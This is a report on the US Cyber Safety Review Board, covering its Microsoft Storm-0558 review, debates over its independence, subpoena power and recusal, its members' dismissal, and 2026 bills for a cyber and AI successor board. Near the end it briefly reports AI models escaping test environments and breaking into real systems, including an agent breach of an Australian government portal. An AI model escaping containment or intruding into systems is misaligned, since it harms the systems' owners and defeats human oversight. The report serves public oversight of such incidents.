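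In May and June 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which investigators link to the Chinese government, read email belonging to 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The victims included Gina Raimondo, then the Commerce Secretary, and Nicholas Burns, then the US ambassador to China. The hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

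Storm-0558 got into email accounts without passwords by forging tokens, the small pieces of data that identify users to Microsoft's email service. Microsoft issues a token when a person logs in and signs it with a secret key, and the mail system accepts a token if its signature is valid. Storm-0558 had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016, so it could sign its own tokens. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let the forged tokens open business and government accounts as well. With the key and the flaw, the hackers could get into almost any account on the service, anywhere in the world.

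The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the break-in. Its security staff had written an alert for unusual access to mailboxes, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", which went off in mid-June. The alert relied on detailed logs that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid for a premium service. Microsoft first assumed that the hackers had stolen passwords or compromised someone's device, and took ten days to realise that they were forging tokens.

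The board called the break-in preventable because Microsoft had missed several chances to stop it:

- Microsoft had meant to retire the 2016 key in March 2021 but delayed doing so.
- It replaced its consumer keys by hand, and in 2021 it stopped replacing them at all after the process contributed to a major outage.
- It had no automatic warning about old keys that were still active.
- It had no check that would have spotted tokens its own systems had not produced.

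The board learned of other cloud companies' stronger defences largely from those companies, which had little reason to disclose their own weaknesses. But its finding that the break-in was preventable does not depend on their accounts, because retiring the key on time would have made it useless.

It is still unclear how the hackers got the key. Microsoft investigated 46 theories. Its leading theory was that the key had leaked from a secure system and that the hackers had found it through an engineer's account they had compromised in 2021, but Microsoft had no evidence that the key had leaked this way. When the board asked about the errors in the explanation Microsoft had published in September 2023, the company called them "not material", but the board disagreed.

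Wyden thought a review of SolarWinds might have prevented this break-in by exposing Microsoft's weaknesses earlier. DHS told ProPublica that the two incidents were "quite different" and that such a review would not necessarily have found the same gaps. If Microsoft's theory is right, the hackers had the key before the board first met, so no review could have stopped the theft. A tough report in 2022 might have pushed Microsoft to retire its old keys before the hackers used one, but only if the board had thought to ask about them.

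The board concluded that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate and requires an overhaul". It said any one of the failures might have been understandable, but that together they showed Microsoft had not given security enough priority. It also noted that Russian hackers had got into Microsoft staff's email accounts a few months later, but it did not investigate that incident.

Of the 25 recommendations, four were for Microsoft and 12 were for all cloud companies. The board wanted Microsoft's leaders to publish a plan with dates and to consider delaying new features until security had improved. It asked cloud companies to give customers basic security logs at no extra charge and keep them for at least six months. The board also recommended a phone alert that people would recognise as genuine. Don Bacon, a congressman whose email the hackers had read, had thought Microsoft's warning looked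 fraudulent.

### Who took part in the Microsoft review

Adkins withdrew from the review, and Dmitri Alperovitch served as deputy chair in her place. Two other private members also recused themselves, as did two officials from the Office of the National Cyber Director and one from the FBI, according to ProPublica. The cyber director's office replaced its two officials with Jake Braun, and the FBI replaced its official with Cynthia Kaiser. DHS would not say why the officials had stepped aside.

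Twelve people took part in the end, eight of them federal officials. Katie Moussouris and Wendi Whitmore are not on the report's list, so they were presumably the other two private members who withdrew. The board interviewed 20 organisations, including CrowdStrike, which Alperovitch had co-founded.

### Microsoft's response

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, answered the report before a House committee on 13 June 2024. In his written testimony, *Microsoft’s work to strengthen cybersecurity protection* (Smith, 2024), he accepted responsibility for every issue the board had raised, "without equivocation or hesitation". He said the company was acting on all 16 recommendations that applied to it and had added 18 security goals of its own. In person he was more defensive at times, according to The Record's *Microsoft president tells lawmakers 'red lines' needed for nation-state attacks* (2024),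 and complained that Microsoft's competitors had seats on the board.

Some of the changes directly addressed what had gone wrong. Microsoft was moving its signing keys into dedicated secure hardware, replacing them automatically and more often, and adding checks for forged tokens. It had hired 1,600 more security engineers that financial year and planned to add 800 security jobs in the next. Smith said the whole effort used the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers.

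The board cannot take credit for all of this. Microsoft had started its security programme in November 2023, during the review, and expanded it in January 2024 after the Russian attack. It expanded the programme again after the board's report and matched its work to the recommendations one by one. That makes this the best-documented effect of the three reviews, although the evidence is Microsoft's own account of unfinished work.

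The board had also quoted a 2002 email in which Bill Gates told all of Microsoft's staff to choose security over new features. Satya Nadella gave employees almost the same instruction in 2024. The new hardware and extra engineers are better evidence of change than Nadella's memo, since Gates's email had not prevented the failures the board described.

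## The dispute over the board's independence and powers

The board bluntly faulted Microsoft, which answered a complaint that Tarah Wheeler had made to senators three months earlier. She said at the homeland security committee's hearing on 17 January 2024 that the board had used its first two reviews to tell people to patch their software and use better login checks, advice her field already knew. She compared this to a crash report saying that the pilot flew into the ground and that pilots should not do that again.

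The Microsoft report did not settle her larger complaint, which was about how the government had set up the board. The other two witnesses shared parts of this complaint. Trey Herr, who directed cybersecurity policy work at the Atlantic Council, a think tank, wanted a stronger and more independent board. John Miller was general counsel of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association of 80 technology companies, including Microsoft and Google. He wanted clearer rules before Congress gave the board any new powers. All three thought a board of this kind was worth having.

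### A board inside the department it advised

DHS housed the board and a DHS official chaired it. The President, the Secretary or the CISA Director chose what it reviewed. Wheeler said that if the NTSB worked this way, the head of the Federal Aviation Administration, Boeing's chief pilot and a Delta executive would be investigating air crashes. She admired several members and called Rob Joyce one of her heroes, but she objected that all the members had other full-time jobs and so lacked the time and freedom for a thorough investigation. In her written statement, she asked for a full-time, non-partisan board in its own agency, with technical staff who could work alongside organisations that had been attacked.

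The NTSB started inside the Department of Transportation. It often had to investigate the FAA, which belonged to the same department, and after a few years Congress made the NTSB independent. Herr thought the Cyber Safety Review Board had the same problem. CISA helps civilian agencies protect their networks, so anyone reviewing a break-in at one of those agencies would also have to judge CISA, which ran the board. Herr wanted the board to leave DHS eventually, but he was in less of a hurry than Wheeler because he thought a young board needed to be close to agencies with money and information.

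Miller called CISA "a viable home for the CSRB", since companies were used to working with it as a partner rather than a regulator. That is a good reason for companies to like the arrangement, but it doesn't address Herr's point about CISA reviewing itself.

DHS could cite the board's rules, under which members voted on their findings and the Secretary could not rewrite them. It could soon also cite the Microsoft report, which showed that members were willing to be severe about one of the government's biggest suppliers. It is harder to say whether they would have been as severe about DHS, because its own conduct was never the main subject of a review and the board did not review SolarWinds, which would have been the obvious test.

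Herr told the senators that they could address how the board chose incidents separately from how members reviewed them. The distinction is useful because members can investigate freely and still never be given an awkward case. He wanted a law requiring the board to publish its criteria for choosing incidents, to explain in each report how the incident met them, and to explain, if Congress asked, why it had passed over another incident.

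Miller's companies also wanted public criteria for choosing what the board reviewed. They thought Log4j had been an obvious choice, but they were less sure about Lapsus$, a group of hackers rather than an incident. CISA and other agencies already published reports on hacking groups, and Senator Maggie Hassan counted at least 14 government bodies that reviewed cyber incidents. CISA's list of selection factors, dated the month after the hearing, partly met the demand, but the board still did not have to explain any particular choice.

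By September 2024, Silvers had moved closer to his critics' position, and DHS wanted board members to be able to open reviews themselves. But DHS did not propose changing the board's membership, which Herr thought mattered just as much. He suggested a board with equal numbers of full-time and part-time members, plus a full-time chair appointed by the President. Everyone would have an equal vote on which cases to take, and the chair could break a tie. The full-time members could then take up a controversial case even if every part-time member objected, but only if the President's appointee agreed.

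### Members who worked for competitors

Miller admitted that his companies disagreed about private-sector members. Some said that security firms see attacks on thousands of customers, so their employees could tell the board things officials did not know. Others worried that members would favour their employers over competitors, or that outsiders would suspect them of it.

The companies also disagreed about the remedy. One wanted a panel of federal agencies to choose the incidents, with private experts helping only with the analysis. Others suggested that only federal employees carry out reviews, perhaps under a small board confirmed by the Senate. Miller asked that companies under review be told in advance which members would take part and have a way to ask a member to step aside.

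Wheeler was blunter. She quoted the Gospel of Matthew's line that where a man's treasure is, his heart will be also, and found it hard to imagine people being independent when they brought another organisation's responsibilities into every meeting. She called recusal "a bare minimum".

DHS relied on its recusal process, which had already kept Adkins and others out of the Microsoft review. Herr made a better argument for keeping private members. He said a board whose members had no possible conflicts would be so remote from the systems it investigated that its work would be "nearly meaningless". He pointed out that officials have conflicts too, because they may be reluctant to find fault with their own agencies. Limiting the reviews to federal employees would largely remove the commercial conflicts but not this one.

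Recusal can also deprive the board of expertise. Google's head of security engineering probably knew as much about defending a cloud service as anyone on the board, but she could not take part in the Microsoft review. Herr wanted the board to bring in substitutes with similar expertise. In that review, only the federal offices had sent replacements.

Both Herr and Miller wanted the board to publish its rules for recusal, a modest request that DHS had little reason to resist. Without published rules or reasons, outsiders could see that a recusal process existed but could not tell how well it worked.

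### The request for subpoena power

DHS had sent Congress its own plan in the spring of 2023, and Silvers and Adkins both discussed it at the RSA Conference that April (Friedman, 2023, *Cyber Safety Review Board leaders discuss progress, next steps*). The plan, DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), would have let the Secretary appoint private members for two-year terms, renewable for up to two more years. It listed academics and operators of critical infrastructure as possible members, which could have brought in the hospitals and power companies that the board lacked. The bill would have made the board permanent but not much more independent, because the Secretary would still have chosen the private members.

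The bill would also have given the board a limited power to issue subpoenas. Herr explained how it would work:

- The board would first ask a company for information, and could issue a subpoena if the company did not comply.
- If the company gave the information voluntarily, regulators could not base an enforcement action on it, and nobody could use it in a civil lawsuit against the company.
- If the board had to use a subpoena, the company would get neither protection.

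A company with something embarrassing to hide would therefore have had good reason to disclose it early. Herr thought this was clever. Miller noted that DHS had also tried to "somewhat insulate" private members from subpoena decisions, so that they would not be voting to subpoena their employers' competitors.

Hassan asked the witnesses what obstacles the board had met without this power, and none of them named a company that had refused to cooperate. Wheeler drew on her own experience of responding to attacks, saying a lawyer had told her to shut up while she was trying to stop data from leaking. She said the real answers were often "about three layers deeper" than what the board was getting. Miller, by contrast, wrote in his testimony that some of his companies had wanted to offer the board their views on Log4j but had found it difficult to reach.

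The refusals the board recorded in its report on its first proceedings are better evidence than either story, because they came in a review that its own members called easy. The companies that Miller described as eager had little to fear from questions about free software that somebody else had written.

Miller argued that subpoenas were premature because CISA was still writing the rules for the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, a 2022 law that requires certain companies to report serious incidents to the agency. He wanted to see what companies would have to report before anyone compelled them to say more. He also thought subpoenas would make CISA an adversary of the companies it worked with. Even if private members had no vote, he said, a company would still receive a subpoena from a board that included its competitors' employees.

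He preferred to protect companies that cooperated, and wanted to keep anything the board obtained, voluntarily or not, out of lawsuits, regulatory cases and public records requests. Companies had reason to be cautious, since the Securities and Exchange Commission had sued SolarWinds and its head of security three months before the hearing. But giving companies the same protection either way would remove the main incentive in DHS's bill to cooperate before a subpoena arrived.

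Herr answered the point about mandatory reports by comparing incident reports to the tabs on the folders that Senate staff carry, and the board's work to the contents. He was right, because a company can promptly report that hackers got in and still say very little about why they were able to.

Wheeler agreed with Miller about the existing board, which she said "absolutely should not have subpoena power" because its industry members might seem to be using it against competitors and its officials might seem to be regulating by the back door. Like Herr, she thought an independent board should have the power, and she expected it to be used rarely. DHS was asking for the power while keeping the board within the department, but Wheeler thought independence had to come first. I think she had the stronger argument in principle, though full independence might have taken a very long time.

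Wheeler and Herr wanted to keep classified material from the board. Wheeler said that secrets made its conclusions harder to check, and that requiring security clearances ruled out too many good investigators. Senator Richard Blumenthal doubted that the board could find out what it needed without classified material. Herr answered that the intelligence agencies should declassify the relevant facts before handing them over. By Silvers's account, little of the material in the first three reviews was classified, so the board could probably have done most of that work under Herr's rule. A fourth review, of Chinese spying in American telephone networks, would have been harder to conduct under it.

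### Getting people to act on the findings

Blumenthal said the NTSB makes excellent recommendations that often lead to no action, and he asked how a cyber board could do better. Herr replied that the FAA must at least consider what the NTSB recommends, and that Congress could put a similar duty on the two or three agencies that mattered most to the board. He also wanted the board to record who had acted on its advice and investigate why others had not.

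Herr acknowledged that this would be harder than in aviation, because the board's advice goes to software companies, phone companies, their customers and many parts of the government. But the government could have started with itself, since CISA was slow to act even on the board's advice about how the board should operate.

### The dismissal of the members

Congress had not passed DHS's bill or any other bill about the board when President Trump returned to office in January 2025. According to Hanson, DHS dismissed all the board's members that month and described the move as an attempt to cut costs. The savings cannot have been large, because the board had a small budget and its private members were unpaid.

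The members were then partway through a review of Salt Typhoon, the hacking of American telephone networks by a group linked to China. In May 2025, Democratic senators Mark Warner, Ron Wyden, Richard Blumenthal and Elissa Slotkin wrote to Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security. They said the dismissals had effectively ended the review and asked her to bring the board back, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group*.

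Representative Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican who now chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, had written to Noem earlier that year. He wanted "a thorough review of the Board's structure prior to its reconstitution" and said there was "no accountability mechanism to prevent conflicts of interest". The second claim was overstated, since DHS had its recusal process. A more defensible criticism would have been that nobody outside DHS could check its decisions.

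In his letter, he assumed that the board could return. Dismissing its members was legally different from abolishing it, because DHS could have appointed new ones without asking Congress for as long as the charter lasted. The practical effect was much the same, however, and Rosenzweig (2026), in *Quo iisti CSRB?*, wrote that Trump had "summarily disbanded the Board". The second charter dated from September 2023 and the board needed an extension every two years, so DHS had to decide by about September 2025 whether to renew it. It is unclear whether DHS renewed it. As of November 2026, DHS had announced no new members.

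Refilling the board would also have been awkward, because its charter had the CISA Director appoint the members. Rosenzweig pointed out that CISA had been without a leader since January 2025 and that Trump's latest nominee faced strong opposition in the Senate.

### The bills of 2026

Two bills introduced in autumn 2026 would create a successor board by law. Both would have it cover AI as well as cybersecurity, but they differ on where to place it.

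Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations in September. Johnson (2026) reported in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* that the President would appoint five members, no more than three from one party, and the Senate would confirm them for five-year terms. The board could subpoena witnesses and would have its own engineers and forensic experts, but it would not assign legal blame. It would coordinate with the Secretary of Commerce rather than DHS.

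This is close to what Wheeler asked for in 2024. The five-year terms would protect members less than they once might have, because a President may now dismiss the heads of independent agencies without cause. But a President could not abolish a board that Congress had created, and would need the Senate's consent to replace its members.

Markey's immediate concern was hacking by AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Several companies' models had recently escaped their closed test environments and broken into real systems. The companies largely controlled what the public learned about these incidents. Outside AI safety groups such as METR and Redwood Research could examine some of the companies' work, but only on the companies' terms.

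Under the bill, the board would review attacks by AI agents on federal systems or critical infrastructure, as well as near misses, in which someone narrowly prevented such an attack. Including near misses is sensible, since companies have even less reason to publish those. But the board's scope may still be too narrow. Johnson also said that OpenAI's agents had breached an Australian government portal in June, and that the Australian government heard about it only in September. The board might not have been able to review that breach, because the portal was not an American system.

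Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act on 17 November. Hanson reported that it would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA to find the root causes of incidents and recommend ways to prevent similar ones. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) covered the bill alongside proposals for safeguards on federal AI agents. Silvers supports the bill. Unlike Markey's bill when he introduced it, this one has sponsors from both parties, but it would put the new board inside CISA, which ran the old one. Herr's objection would therefore apply whenever a review involved CISA's own work. Hanson mentioned subpoena power for Markey's board but not for this one.

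The ROOT CAUSE Act followed that month's failures at Microsoft, the FAA and elsewhere. Lauren Zabierek, who used to work at CISA, told Hanson that "software doesn't have to be hacked to cause harm" and that nobody routinely investigates its failures. The old board could probably have reviewed a serious accident, because the definition of a significant cyber incident depends on harm, not intent, but it never reviewed one. A board that looks for root causes could take up such failures more naturally than Markey's, which is designed mainly around attacks by AI agents.

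Both bills went to committee. If Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, their sponsors will have to introduce them again.
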